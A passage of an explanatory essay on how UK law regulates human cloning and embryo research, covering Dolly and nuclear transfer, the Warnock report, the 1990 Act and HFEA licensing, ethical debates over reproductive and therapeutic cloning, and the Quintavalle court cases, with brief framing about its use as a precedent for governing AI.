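# Human cloning and germline engineering in UK and Australian law, and their use as precedents for governing AI

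## What cloning is, and how Britain came to regulate embryos

Cloning means producing an organism with the same genes, or nearly the same genes, as an existing one. Bacteria and many plants reproduce this way naturally, and scientists have cloned mammals from adult cells since the 1990s. In the United Kingdom, placing a cloned human embryo in a woman is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, but scientists may create cloned human embryos for research with a licence from the national regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). Both rules are in the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* ("the 1990 Act"), which Parliament has amended several times, most heavily in 2008.

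Britain regulated embryology by setting up a committee of inquiry, passing a statute and creating a licensing regulator. Some people who work on AI policy present this as a model for regulating AI. Others cite the cloning bans as evidence that governments can stop a powerful technology, and so could stop superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks).

### Nuclear transfer, step by step

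Nearly every cell in an animal's body holds a full set of the animal's DNA in a compartment called the nucleus. Eggs and sperm each hold only half a set, and fertilisation combines the halves. In nuclear transfer, a scientist replaces an egg's nucleus with one from a body cell, which already has the full set, so no sperm is needed. British legal texts call this procedure cell nuclear replacement, and scientists call it somatic cell nuclear transfer ("somatic" means "of the body").

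The best-known case is Dolly the sheep, whom Ian Wilmut's team at the Roslin Institute in Scotland produced in 1996. The procedure went roughly like this:

1. The team took cells from the mammary gland of a six-year-old ewe, grew them in the laboratory and made them quiescent, meaning that the cells stopped dividing.
2. They collected unfertilised eggs from a different strain of sheep, at the stage of maturity when a sperm would normally enter, and removed the nuclei.
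3. They put a mammary cell against each emptied egg and sent electric pulses through the pair. The pulses loosened the cell membranes so that the two fused. They also set the egg developing, which is ordinarily the sperm's job.
4. Some of the reconstructed eggs divided and grew into early embryos.
5. The team moved those embryos into the wombs of other ewes.

*Genomic Equivalence and Cloning*, a textbook supplement from Oxford University Press, reports that the researchers started with 434 eggs and ended with one lamb from an adult cell. The team reconstructed 277 of the eggs, a figure the supplement wrongly gives as the number of embryos implanted. Only 29 of the reconstructed eggs became embryos that the team could transfer. Dolly, the only survivor, was born on 5 July 1996, and her birth became public the following February.

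Dolly was the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. As Scientific American's *A Clone in Sheep's Clothing* (1997) explained, other researchers had already cloned mammals using nuclei from embryonic cells, and Wilmut's own group had published such a result with sheep a year earlier. As an embryo grows, its cells specialise into types such as skin, muscle and gland, and biologists did not know whether specialising permanently disabled some of the genes needed to build a whole animal. Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues (1997), in *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells*, concluded from Dolly's birth that specialising had not done so, at least in the cell she came from. An adult mammal could therefore be cloned, and people saw at once that the same might be true of an adult human.

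The copy is not quite exact. Cells contain mitochondria, small structures that supply energy and carry a little DNA of their own, outside the nucleus. A child inherits this DNA from the mother, through the egg. A clone made by nuclear transfer gets its nuclear DNA from the body cell, but its mitochondria come largely or wholly from whoever supplied the egg.

The first four steps are the same whatever the scientist wants the embryo for. Placing the embryo in a womb so that a child is born is called reproductive cloning. Keeping it in the laboratory, for research or as a source of stem cells, is called therapeutic cloning or research cloning. Opponents of embryo research deny that this difference matters morally in the way supporters of the research claim. Stem cells can keep dividing and can also turn into more specialised cells, and those from an embryo a few days old can become almost any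 tissue in the body. Stem cells from a cloned embryo would have the patient's own nuclear DNA, so tissue grown from them might escape rejection by the patient's immune system. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, then a health minister, had this sort of work in mind in November 2001 when he spoke of treating Parkinson's disease, cancers and diabetes. He added that a considerable amount of laboratory work would have to come first, according to Hansard (2001), the official record of Parliament.

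### Procedures that resemble cloning

Embryo splitting, a much older technique, also produces genetic copies. Nineteenth-century embryologists split frog, sea urchin and salamander embryos after the first cell divisions and found that, if they did it early enough, each part grew into a whole animal. Identical twins form naturally in the same way. A doctor who split a human embryo could give a patient two chances of pregnancy from one fertilised egg. Nuclear transfer can copy a person who has already lived for decades, but splitting copies only a new, unknown embryo. British law also treats the two differently. Lord Hunt told the House of Lords that the HFEA's licensing powers covered embryos created by fertilisation, and that nobody could split one for treatment because the HFEA had said it would not license the procedure. The obstacle he described was the regulator's own policy, which it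 could in principle change without a vote in Parliament.

Gene editing alters chosen stretches of DNA, whereas cloning an animal the way Dolly was cloned copies the nuclear DNA unchanged. Which cells are edited matters most for the law. An edit to an adult patient's blood cells is not passed on to the patient's children. An edit to an egg, a sperm or an early embryo is called a germline change, because it can reach every cell of the resulting person, including their own eggs or sperm, and so can pass to descendants. Cloning and germline editing share few techniques, but the 1990 Act now deals with both in the same few lines, which require any embryo placed in a woman to come from an egg and a sperm and to have unaltered DNA.

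Mitochondrial donation falls between these. Some mothers carry faults in their mitochondrial DNA that cause serious disease in their children. To avoid this, doctors move the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg, or from an embryo made with it, into a donor's egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria. The physical procedure is very close to nuclear transfer. According to *Scientific and Ethical Issues in Mitochondrial Donation*, researchers worked out how to move nuclei between fertilised mouse embryos before anyone had reported a disease-causing mutation in mitochondrial DNA, and people thought of the medical use only years later. The child is not a clone, because the nuclear DNA still comes from an egg and a sperm.

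### From Louise Brown to the Warnock report

Britain had begun to regulate embryos long before Dolly, because of in vitro fertilisation (IVF). In IVF a doctor brings egg and sperm together in a dish, lets the embryo grow for a few days and then transfers it to the womb. The first child conceived by IVF, Louise Brown, was born in Oldham in July 1978. Her mother's fallopian tubes were severely deformed, and her parents had been trying to conceive for nine years. *The beginning of becoming a human* describes police guards outside the hospital. It also describes a very large demand for the treatment, as people at the time believed that about one in ten British families was childless.

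Public attitudes shifted fairly quickly after the birth, from initial favour to criticism (Cavaliere 2017, *A 14-day limit for bioethics*). This was partly because IVF left spare embryos, and somebody had to decide what should happen to them, in particular whether scientists could experiment on them. Some people held that human life deserved full protection from fertilisation onwards. Others pointed to what research could do for infertile couples and for women who miscarried.

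In July 1982 the government appointed a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its members included doctors, lawyers, scientists, social workers and a theologian. Its terms of reference covered "recent and potential developments" in the field, so it had to consider techniques that did not yet exist. But the committee admitted that it could "react only to what we knew, and what we could realistically foresee", as quoted in *Warnock and its contested legacy in relation to donor conceived families* (Redhead, Barker and colleagues, 2025).

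Nearly 300 organisations and individuals working in human reproduction gave evidence to the committee, 21 of them in person, and the public sent another 695 letters and submissions, according to *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence* (Hammond-Browning 2015). It is harder to establish how the committee used this evidence, because nobody published it, the report does not explain how the members weighed it, and by 2015 the House of Commons Library had mislaid most of the organisations' submissions. Hammond-Browning presumes that the members considered everything, based on remarks in the report and Warnock's later statements, and this inference is probably right.

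The committee published its report in July 1984, and Norman Fowler, the Secretary of State for Social Services, summarised its main recommendations for the Commons the same day (Hansard, 1984). The committee considered IVF, egg and embryo donation and research on human embryos ethically acceptable under stringent controls. It recommended that researchers need a licence and stop at the 14th day after fertilisation, a limit it chose as a compromise between the camps. It also recommended that a new independent statutory body, with many lay members, license research and infertility services and inspect the centres, and that commercial surrogacy be a crime. The committee wanted the law to allow scientists to create embryos specifically for research. Three members refused to endorse the recommendations on embryo research.

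### Six years without a law

Parliament's first response was hostile. In February 1985 the Commons backed Enoch Powell's Unborn Children (Protection) Bill, which would have banned all experimental use of IVF embryos, by 238 votes to 66. The bill never became law, but the size of the vote confirmed scientists' fears that most MPs opposed embryo research.

The next month the Medical Research Council, which funds medical science, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists founded the Voluntary Licensing Authority as a stopgap regulator until the government legislated. A centre that wanted to offer IVF or to study human eggs, sperm or embryos applied with its research proposals, and members of the authority normally visited the centre before deciding, according to AIM25's archive record, *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority*. The authority had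 no statutory powers, so a scientist who ignored it broke no law. It continued nonetheless, and had become the Interim Licensing Authority by December 1989, when a minister described its work in an answer to the Commons (Hansard, 1989).

Meanwhile, opinion in Parliament reversed. The government published its plans for legislation in 1987, and the 1990 Act, which allowed embryo research much as Warnock had proposed, received royal assent on 1 November 1990. Hammond-Browning, drawing on the sociologist Michael Mulkay's history of the debate, attributes the reversal to scientists presenting a united front while their religious opponents fragmented. *The embryo as moral work object* calls the creation of the HFEA crucial to the Act's passage because it offered a way to hold scientists publicly accountable. These explanations are compatible, since the united profession was asking for the supervision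 that the bill provided. By then the voluntary authority had also been issuing licences for several years, which gave MPs a working example, though it is unclear how much this influenced them.

Most of the Act came into force on 1 August 1991, thirteen years after Louise Brown's birth. The HFEA has kept records of fertility treatments since that date. The arrangement has lasted. In July 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care (2026) published an agreement on how it and the HFEA will work together until 2029. Cave, in *The Warnock Report on Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984)*, credits the committee with a "pioneering regulatory model" useful to other countries and to other ethically charged sciences.

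### Crimes, licences and conditions

The 1990 Act controls what people do with embryos outside the body, and it has three tools for the purpose.

The strictest is the outright crime, an act that the HFEA cannot license, whatever the applicant's reasons. It is a crime to place in a woman any embryo other than a "permitted embryo", a category that excludes clones. It is also a crime to put a human embryo in an animal, or to keep one in the laboratory beyond 14 days of development or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first. The primitive streak is the band of cells that shows where the body will form. The maximum sentence for each of these crimes is ten years.

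Most work in the field falls under a softer rule, which makes an act criminal only if it is done without a licence. Creating a human embryo outside the body is the main example, and keeping or using one is generally another. Doing these things without a licence carries a sentence of up to two years in prison, as does knowingly or recklessly giving the HFEA false information to get one. Redhead and colleagues call the whole scheme broadly permissive, since it prohibits only the most contentious things, such as reproductive cloning, and leaves everything else to the regulator. That is a fair description of what the law allows, though researchers might be more aware of needing permission before they can start.

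The third tool is the set of conditions attached to the licence. The Act lists some under the heading *Licence conditions*, and the HFEA can add its own. In general the work must stay on the named premises, under the supervision of a named "person responsible". HFEA staff may enter at any reasonable time to inspect equipment and records or watch the work. The centre must keep proper records and follow the Act's rules on consent, and nobody may pay or be paid for eggs, sperm or embryos unless the HFEA has authorised it. According to the HFEA's *How we regulate*, a licence runs for up to four years, inspectors visit at least every two years, sometimes unannounced, and a licence committee reads their report. If the committee is worried, it can vary, suspend or, in extreme cases, revoke the licence. A centre that carried on creating embryos after losing its licence would be committing a crime,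 so criminal law ultimately backs even the conditions on record-keeping.

Parliament had cloning in mind when it first set up this system. The 1990 Act, as originally passed, prohibited licences for replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell with a nucleus from elsewhere. Six years later the Roslin team cloned a sheep using an unfertilised egg from which they had removed the nucleus, and the clause did not mention eggs.

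## Why the law separates reproductive from therapeutic cloning

A scientist who wants a cloned child and a scientist who wants cloned stem cells do the same work for about the first five days. If all goes well, each produces a blastocyst, a ball of 100 to 200 cells. The first scientist then passes it to a doctor, who places it in a womb, while the second extracts its stem cells, which destroys it.

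The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, argued in *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002) that the blastocyst is the same being whatever happens to it next. It pointed out that nobody speaks of "reproductive IVF" and "research IVF", though scientists have used IVF embryos for both purposes. A law that forbids reproductive cloning and allows therapeutic cloning therefore cannot distinguish them by the embryo itself. British law distinguishes them by the next step, the transfer to a womb.

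People object to reproductive cloning mostly out of concern for the person who would be born, and to therapeutic cloning for nearly the opposite reason, that the scientist makes an embryo and ensures that nobody will be born from it. Someone who thinks an early embryo has the moral standing of a person may well consider therapeutic cloning worse.

### Objections to cloning a child

Almost everyone accepts the safety objection to cloning a person. When the House of Lords debated a ban in November 2001, Lord Winston, a fertility specialist with an HFEA research licence, gave the biological reasons, according to Hansard. Some genes work normally only if the copy from a particular parent is active, a pattern called imprinting. Cloning appeared to disrupt this pattern, which would explain why so many cloned animals were abnormally heavy or light. Winston expected that many other genes also functioned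 abnormally. He also thought that any attempt to clone a person at that time would almost certainly fail, because human embryos so often have the wrong number of chromosomes.

Later animal experiments were not much more successful for a long time. *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action*, part of a 2015 report in the American journal The New Atlantis, reviewed the evidence while arguing for a ban on all human cloning. As of 2010, only about 1 to 3 per cent of cloned animal embryos transferred to females led to live births. One team transferred 67 cloned rhesus monkey embryos to ten females and got five pregnancies and no births. The longest pregnancy ended in miscarriage at 81 days, about halfway to term. Among clones that survived to birth, defects were fairly uncommon in mice and pigs, but in the median cattle study 44 per cent of the clones had them. Human cloning would put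 women through these pregnancies, and many would miscarry.

These figures are now old. Researchers have since cloned macaque monkeys that showed no sign of abnormal development. Oversized newborns also occur after IVF, so cloning may not be the cause.

Leon Kass, the American physician and ethicist who later chaired the President's Council, made a version of the safety objection that better technique does not fully answer. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Kass (1998) argued that any attempt to clone a human being would be an unethical experiment on the resulting child, who could not have agreed to it. If so, nobody can ethically find out whether human cloning works. But the same reasoning would have ruled out the first IVF birth. Good results in monkeys could make a first human attempt less reckless, and at some point the remaining risk would be no larger than risks that doctors and parents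 already take.

Some philosophers reply that a cloned child with a heart defect would not have existed without the cloning, so it is hard to say that cloning made the child worse off. Kass dismissed this as cleverness and said that people obviously can wrong children in the act of conceiving them, for instance by passing on HIV. His example does not answer the objection, but a legislature does not need to answer it. It can forbid a procedure because too many of the people born from it would be seriously ill.

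Other objections concern the child's identity. A clone would grow up with genes that somebody else had already lived with, and Kass expected that people would always compare the child with that person. He argued that parents would clone a basketball star, or "dear old Dad", because of who the original was, and would be likely to steer the child towards the original's life or away from it. He feared that a child raised this way would lack the independence to choose freely.

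Winston told the Lords that Britain already had perhaps 20,000 to 25,000 clones in the form of identical twins, who on the whole did not suffer from it. But twins start life together, so neither grows up knowing how the other's life turned out. Earl Howe, speaking for the Conservative opposition, seems to have had this in mind. In Hansard he claims that every child has a right to a genetic mother and father, and a right to a genetic identity separate from that of any adult already living. A clone of an adult would violate the second right as he worded it, but twins do not. Whether the age gap would burden a child is an empirical question that nobody can study without cloned people.

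### Kass on repugnance

Kass is best known for a different argument, that people should trust their revulsion at human cloning, even though most of them cannot explain it. He admitted that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once disgusted them. But he held that in crucial cases revulsion expresses a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words. He compared it to people's horror at incest between father and daughter. Few people think the genetic risks of inbreeding explain what is wrong with such incest, and few would doubt their horror because they could not fully explain it.

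Kass did offer a partial explanation of what is wrong with cloning. In ordinary procreation, two people have a child whose genetic make-up neither of them chose. The child joins two family lines and is new to both parents. In cloning, someone selects a known genotype and has it made. Kass thought a maker always stands above the thing made, and he called this relation a form of despotism, even where the parents are kind. Cloning would also confuse kinship, since a woman who cloned herself would be raising her own genetic twin.

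The incest comparison gives Kass less support than he needed. He concedes that some repugnance responds to a real wrong and some fades, but he offers no test for telling them apart in advance, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to call the feeling mere timidity. The second part of his case is stronger because people can examine it, but it applies well beyond cloning. Kass himself called cloning a giant step towards manufacturing children and "not the first one". Much of what he says would also count against IVF and egg donation, which most British voters and legislators have accepted for decades.

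Kass's argument also applies to research. If it is wrong to produce a human embryo without a mother and father, the wrong is done when the embryo is created, whatever its purpose. Bruno Quintavalle, leader of the anti-abortion ProLife Alliance, used Kass's argument this way in an article for the Progress Educational Trust attacking a 2003 court ruling on therapeutic cloning.

### If cloning became safe

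The National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which advised Bill Clinton, concluded in 1997 that cloning a child was unacceptable "at this time" and proposed a ban of three to five years. A temporary ban fits an objection based on safety, which weakens as the technique improves. The President's Council on Bioethics wanted reasons that would last. CBHD's *To Clone or Not to Clone*, an account by the council's executive director, praises the council's 2002 report for making a case against cloned babies that does not depend on the current state of technology.

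If cloning were as safe as IVF, the objections about experimentation and injury would no longer apply. The remaining objections would be that the parents chose the child's genotype, that family relationships would be confused, and that the child might exist to serve somebody else's purpose. Critics often cite Immanuel Kant's rule against treating a person merely as a means. But parents have always had children for reasons of their own, such as company or an heir, and no child has ever consented to being born or chosen their own genes. Ronald Green, an American ethicist, argued from this that parents would love a cloned child much as they love any other, and that upbringing and surroundings would make the clone a different person from the original.

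The philosopher Michael Sandel agreed that no child chooses their genes, so he objected instead to the parents' wish for mastery, which he thought would erode the sense that life is a gift. Jürgen Habermas worried about equality between citizens. He thought people can meet as equals partly because no one designed their natures or knew them in advance, which would not be true of people who were cloned. Neither argument depends on a cloned person being unhappy or unhealthy, so both would still apply if cloning became safe, but they persuade only people who already think that an unplanned origin matters.

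A couple whose newborn has died might learn that they cannot have another child by any other known method and ask a doctor to clone the baby. If the procedure were safe, someone who judges by harm and consent would struggle to say no, while someone who thinks that choosing a genotype is wrong in itself would still refuse. Some philosophers argue that any remaining objection to safe cloning is also an objection to having children at all. That seems to go too far, because ordinary parents do not choose a genotype that already belongs to somebody, but it does show that much of the case against reproductive cloning depends on its being unsafe.

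The reasons for wanting a cloned child are also weak. Couples who carry a genetic disease can use donor eggs or sperm, or have doctors test their IVF embryos and transfer only healthy ones. A ban on reproductive cloning therefore deprives very few people of anything they could not get another way, which helps explain why politicians who disagree about why such cloning is wrong can vote for the same bill.

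### The case for cloning embryos in the laboratory

Therapeutic cloning had many more potential beneficiaries than reproductive cloning. Lord Patel, an obstetrician who chaired a genetics committee at the Medical Research Council, gave the Lords the main medical reason for it. According to Hansard, he hoped the research would lead to tissue matched to patients, so that they would not need lifelong drugs to suppress their immune systems.

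Winston was more cautious. He thought the mitochondrial DNA that comes with the egg might be enough to provoke rejection. Cells cloned from a patient could also contain the fault that had caused the disease, so putting them back might only start it again. That fault is useful in research, because scientists can clone an embryo from someone with an inherited disease, grow the affected cells in a dish, watch what goes wrong in them and test drugs on them.

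Therapeutic cloning destroys embryos, so the case for it also depends on an embryo's moral status. Supporters usually hold that an embryo a few days old deserves some respect but not the protection due to a person. It has no nervous system and feels nothing. It may still split into twins, which makes it odd to call it one particular individual. Lord Walton, a neurologist, added that vast numbers of embryos naturally fail to implant.

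*The Case Against Cloning-for-Biomedical-Research*, from the same New Atlantis report, answers the point about twins by noting that each half of a divided flatworm can grow into a worm, yet nobody doubts that there was a single worm beforehand. This shows that the possibility of twinning cannot settle the matter by itself. Walton's point is weaker still, since a high natural death rate does not normally make killing acceptable. The remaining argument is that a being that cannot experience anything, and never has, does not yet have a person's claims on others. The New Atlantis rejects this on the ground that an embryo is already a human organism. People have long argued about this, and cloning adds almost nothing new to the debate.

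### The case against it

Therapeutic cloning raises the question of whether it is wrong to create an embryo in order to use it up. Research on leftover IVF embryos does not, because those embryos were created in the hope of a pregnancy. Lord Alton, a persistent opponent of embryo research, said that if reproductive cloning turns human life into a commodity, therapeutic cloning does so even more. But the distinction matters mainly to people who think embryos are less than persons but more than cells. Anyone who considers embryos persons will also object to destroying leftover ones, while those who see them as merely cells will think making one for research is no worse than growing any other tissue.

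Opponents also said that scientists did not need cloned embryos. Alton argued for using adult stem cells, which come from a patient's own body. Patel replied that these were scarce and could turn into only a few kinds of tissue, though he hoped that embryo research would eventually teach scientists how to make adult cells behave like embryonic ones. Japanese researchers did this with mouse cells in 2006, and scientists soon did it with human cells, in both cases without making any embryos. For anyone who thinks that an embryo deserves some respect, this weakens the case for cloning, because some of the benefits that might justify destroying embryos can now be achieved without them.

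Another objection concerns the risk to women who provide eggs for cloning. A woman takes hormones that make her ovaries produce several eggs at once, and a doctor then removes them surgically. The New Atlantis cites estimates that 3 to 10 per cent of egg retrievals in IVF clinics lead to moderate or severe ovarian hyperstimulation syndrome, which in rare cases causes blood clots or death. Research donors may run a lower risk than fertility patients, but they get no treatment in return. Cloning could also require many eggs. One of the teams that cloned human embryos in 2014 expected about 10 per cent of eggs to reach the blastocyst stage, which means roughly ten eggs for each usable embryo.

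Few women volunteer to provide eggs without payment. In a survey of 230 women whom a Columbia University programme paid $8,000 each for their eggs, only 2 per cent said they would have provided them for nothing. The bioethicists Françoise Baylis and Carolyn McLeod argue that no payment scheme can ensure that rich and poor women take part equally. This is a serious objection, and it does not depend on concern for the embryo. It supports tight rules on recruitment and payment more clearly than it supports a ban, since women also sell eggs for fertility treatment.

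### Whether research leads to cloned babies

Many opponents of therapeutic cloning fear that it will lead to reproductive cloning. CORDIS's *UK House of Lords approves therapeutic cloning for medical research* reported that a House of Lords select committee endorsed therapeutic cloning on 27 February 2002 as a source of material for medical research. The same day Human Genetics Alert, a campaign group in London, called this another step towards reproductive cloning. It argued that if British scientists learned how to make viable cloned embryos, scientists abroad could immediately use the technique to make babies. The New Atlantis similarly describes creating the embryo as the hard part, and transferring it as much like transferring any IVF embryo.

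The argument also has a political version. In *Preventing a Brave New World*, an essay he submitted to Congress, Kass wrote that a stock of cloned embryos in laboratories would make it easier for someone to implant them, and that a ban on all human cloning was the only real hope of preventing the birth of cloned people. Embryos are small and easy to move, he argued, and an illicit transfer would look like an ordinary IVF appointment. He also thought that once scientists had built careers on cloning, they might lose interest in defending a ban.

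Baroness Warnock, whose committee laid the groundwork for the 1990 Act, welcomed the 2001 bill as an answer to this fear. She told the Lords that making reproductive cloning a crime in primary legislation would leave the slippery slope "definitively blocked", and that people could then go back to arguing about whether embryo research was wrong in itself. Her answer is a good one for Britain, where a later government would have to persuade Parliament to repeal the ban. But the ban does not stop a laboratory overseas from using published British research to clone a person.

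Later events count against the prediction, though not conclusively. Scientists obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013 and published their method, but no cloned child is known to have been born since. Human Genetics Alert was probably right that the knowledge would spread, but it has so far been wrong about how soon anyone would use it to produce a child.

A ban on transfer obliges scientists to let every cloned embryo die, which even the ban's supporters may find uncomfortable. The New Atlantis calls such statutes "clone-and-kill" laws and considers them "morally odious" for that reason. This consequence is tolerable to those who give the embryo a limited status, and the 14-day limit already has the same effect on every embryo that stays in the laboratory.

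### Whether all cloning is reproductive

Baroness Knight of Collingtree, a Conservative peer, rejected the distinction in the 2001 debate. According to Hansard, she said it was incorrect to pretend there were two kinds of cloning, because all human cloning is reproductive, whether the embryo is meant for experiments or for a womb. She wanted Parliament to ban the creation of cloned embryos.

The President's Council on Bioethics later set out the reasoning behind this view. Nuclear transfer makes a new human organism with its genes already in place, and everything that affects it afterwards, including the womb, is part of its environment. Reproduction has therefore happened by the time the egg starts to divide. The council added that this description does not by itself show that the embryo deserves the protection given to a person.

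No speaker in the Lords rebutted Knight directly. The philosopher Baroness O'Neill came closest when she described an embryo as an organism that may develop into a child "if implanted successfully". An embryo that is never implanted cannot become a child, so a government can prevent cloned children without banning research. Lord Hunt, the minister, said only that there was a "different order of consideration". He argued that both Houses had repeatedly made clear that they opposed reproductive cloning, whereas the Lords had voted by a large majority that January to allow therapeutic cloning.

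Knight used "reproductive" to mean producing a new organism, while the government used it to mean producing a birth. Each was right in their own sense. The reply about transfer shows that no child is at stake in research, but it doesn't show that nothing is at stake, because only the scientist's actions keep the embryo from becoming a child. Knight's definition could not justify a ban without a further premise about what is owed to an embryo.

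### Loaded words

The argument over names mattered because the names influence how people judge the research. "Therapeutic cloning" sounds like medicine, and the Bishop of St Albans asked the Lords who could be against anything therapeutic. The President's Council on Bioethics objected that the research does not yet treat anyone, and certainly does not treat the embryo. It drew a comparison with kidney surgery, where doctors might call removing a cancerous kidney therapeutic, but not removing a healthy one to benefit someone else.

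"Research cloning" is more accurate, though some supporters disliked it because it suggests curiosity for its own sake. Others wanted to replace the whole term with "nuclear transplantation", and in 2002 the journal *Science* published an article titled "Please don't call it cloning!" The council thought this term hid what the procedure produces, and joked that using it was like calling walking "sequential alternate leg advancement".

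The council settled on "cloning-to-produce-children" and "cloning-for-biomedical-research". These terms are clear, but they are not neutral either. Both begin with the same noun, which suggests that the act is the same in each case and its purpose is secondary, as Knight believed. The Linacre Centre, a Catholic bioethics institute, used similar terms, "cloning for birth" and "cloning for transplantation", in *A Submission to The House of Lords Select Committee*. The usual British terms, "reproductive" and "therapeutic" cloning, favour the other side, because calling one kind "reproductive" implies that the other is not.

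The choice of definition can also change what a statute appears to do. If a bill defines "cloning" as placing a cloned embryo in a womb, its sponsors can announce a ban on human cloning while scientists go on making cloned embryos. The British government's 2001 bill avoided the problem by mentioning neither cloning nor nuclear transfer in its operative text. Hunt explained that such terms meant different things to different people in a fast-moving science.

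### What a legislature can do

A legislature can ban both practices, ban one, or regulate both. Banning both suits people who think an embryo has a person's rights, and also people like Kass who doubt that a ban on transfer would work, but it gives up whatever the research would have found. Regulating both would mean treating reproductive cloning as another fertility procedure, which a regulator could license once it was safe enough. A few bioethicists have argued against banning reproductive cloning, but hardly any politicians have. A country could also allow cloned births and ban the research, which a strict defender of embryos might find more consistent than the reverse, but this option has had no serious support.

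Britain bans reproductive cloning but licenses cloning for research. This position appeals to people who give the early embryo some moral weight, but less than a person's, and who trust the authorities to stop cloned embryos from being transferred to a womb. A legislature can also ban reproductive cloning and postpone the decision on research. Kamenetsky's *Bioethics council still divided* reports that the US President's Council unanimously supported a ban on cloning to produce children, but that ten members wanted a four-year moratorium on research cloning and seven wanted to allow it under regulation.

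The US Senate reached a similar deadlock. According to CBHD, one sizeable minority of senators would not accept a bill that allowed research cloning and another wanted to permit it, so no bill could advance, even though hardly anyone defended cloning babies. The British government had avoided this problem in 2001 by putting only the ban on reproductive cloning to Parliament. Australia banned both kinds of cloning in 2002, then allowed research cloning in 2006.

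## Whether a cloned embryo is an "embryo" in law

Britain could license research on cloned embryos only if they counted as "embryos" under the 1990 Act. Under a court ruling that stood from November 2001 to January 2002, they did not.

Nearly every rule in the Act depends on the word "embryo". If a cloned embryo were not legally an embryo, a scientist could make one, grow it for as long as it would live and try to start a pregnancy with it, all without the HFEA's permission.

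### The wording of 1990

Section 1(1) of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, as originally passed, defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". It added that references to an embryo include "an egg in the process of fertilisation", and that fertilisation is not complete until the egg has divided into two cells. Together, these provisions covered the whole process of fertilisation, which takes many hours. The wording must have seemed harmless in 1990, but nuclear transfer involves no sperm and therefore no fertilisation.

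The drafters took fertilisation for granted elsewhere too. They counted the 14-day limit from "the day when the gametes are mixed". Nuclear transfer doesn't mix gametes (eggs and sperm), so on a literal reading the limit had no starting date for a cloned embryo.

Parliament addressed cloning only in section 3(3)(d), which said that a licence could not authorise "replacing a nucleus of a cell of an embryo" with a nucleus from a cell of "any person, embryo or subsequent development of an embryo". The ban did not cover the method that produced Dolly, because the Roslin team had started with an unfertilised egg rather than an embryo. Any ban that names a technique, including some proposed bans on advanced AI, can fail to cover other techniques that achieve the same result.

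### Three courts in sixteen months

In the summer of 2001 Bruno Quintavalle, for the ProLife Alliance, asked the High Court to rule that a cloned embryo was not an "embryo" under section 1(1), and that the HFEA therefore had no power to license work on it. His fallback argument was that, even if it was an embryo, section 3(3)(d) prohibited the work.

An anti-abortion group argued that cloned embryos had no legal protection. *Never mind the law on cloning*, published by the Progress Educational Trust (PET), a charity that publishes commentary on fertility and genetics, points out what the group stood to gain. If it won, the government would need a new Act of Parliament to regulate cloned embryos, and opponents of the research could then fight the bill in both Houses.

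On 15 November 2001 Mr Justice Crane accepted the Pro-Life Alliance's main argument. According to the case summary *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)*, the Act made fertilisation a prerequisite, and a clone had not gone through it. The government had expected to win. Eleven days later Lord Hunt told the Lords that the government's lawyers had advised that judges would consider the Act's purpose rather than read its words literally (Hansard, 2001). Ministers had relied on that advice when they treated every human embryo as regulated.

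The ruling meant that nobody needed permission for human cloning, although the group that won it wanted all human cloning banned. The government appealed, and meanwhile hurried a bill through Parliament to make it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman. One peer complained that creating a cloned embryo would still be legal, and that the uncertainty could last nine or twelve months if the case went to the highest court (Hansard).

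The Court of Appeal heard the case on 16 January 2002 and ruled for the government two days later, according to ICLR's *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2002). PET quoted Lord Phillips, who presided, as saying that Parliament would certainly have included cloning in the Act if it had known of the technique in 1990. The court ordered the Alliance to pay costs estimated at £100,000 and refused it permission to appeal. Quintavalle said the judges had "usurped the functions of Parliament" and petitioned the House of Lords directly. Its senior judges, the Law Lords, were then the UK's highest court. Five of them heard the case in February 2003 and unanimously ruled against Quintavalle on 13 March.

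### How the Law Lords read the Act

Lord Bingham gave the fullest account of the method, which lawyers call purposive interpretation. A court should read a disputed phrase in the context of the whole statute, and the statute in the context of the problem that led Parliament to pass it. Its task, within the permissible bounds of interpretation, is "to give effect to Parliament's purpose". According to the summary of *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, he thought a strictly literal approach would lead drafters to try to provide for every contingency, and that judges absorbed in the small print might frustrate what Parliament was trying to do.

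He also had to explain how words from 1990 could apply to something that scientists first did years later. He answered that a word's meaning stays the same but the range of things it covers can grow. An Act about dogs can never apply to cats, but it can apply to animals that people did not regard as dogs when Parliament passed it and do now. He cited a judge in the 1970s who had to decide whether a tape recording was a "document". The judge held that it was, because a main function of documents is to give information and a tape recording does that.

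Lord Steyn reached the same conclusion by distinguishing two kinds of statute. Parliament passes some Acts to deal with a particular grievance, and judges may have to read those as people understood them at the time. Most Acts are "always speaking", meaning that judges apply them to present-day conditions. The Alliance's barrister did not claim that the 1990 Act was one of the exceptions, and Steyn thought he was right not to. A court could therefore read the Act in the light of current science without first finding its wording ambiguous. Steyn called this "a benign principle designed to achieve the wishes of Parliament", and the High Court later quoted the passage in *British Pregnancy Advisory Service v Secretary of State for Health* (2011).

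None of this tells a judge when to stop. For that the Law Lords used a test from a 1981 abortion case. The Abortion Act 1967 required a doctor to terminate the pregnancy, and by the 1970s nurses were carrying out much of the work under a newer method that used drugs. The majority held that this was lawful if a doctor started the treatment and stayed in charge. Lord Wilberforce dissented, but later judges adopted his account of how to apply an old statute to a new state of affairs. On his test, a court may extend the statute in either of two situations:

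- The new facts belong to the "same genus of facts" as those for which Parliament made its policy.
- The legislation has a clear purpose that a court can fulfil only by making the extension.

Wilberforce warned that judges should be less willing to extend an Act that Parliament meant to be narrow, and much less willing if the new thing differs in kind or scale from what Parliament had in mind. He also said they must not fill a gap by asking what Parliament would have done if it had known about the new thing.

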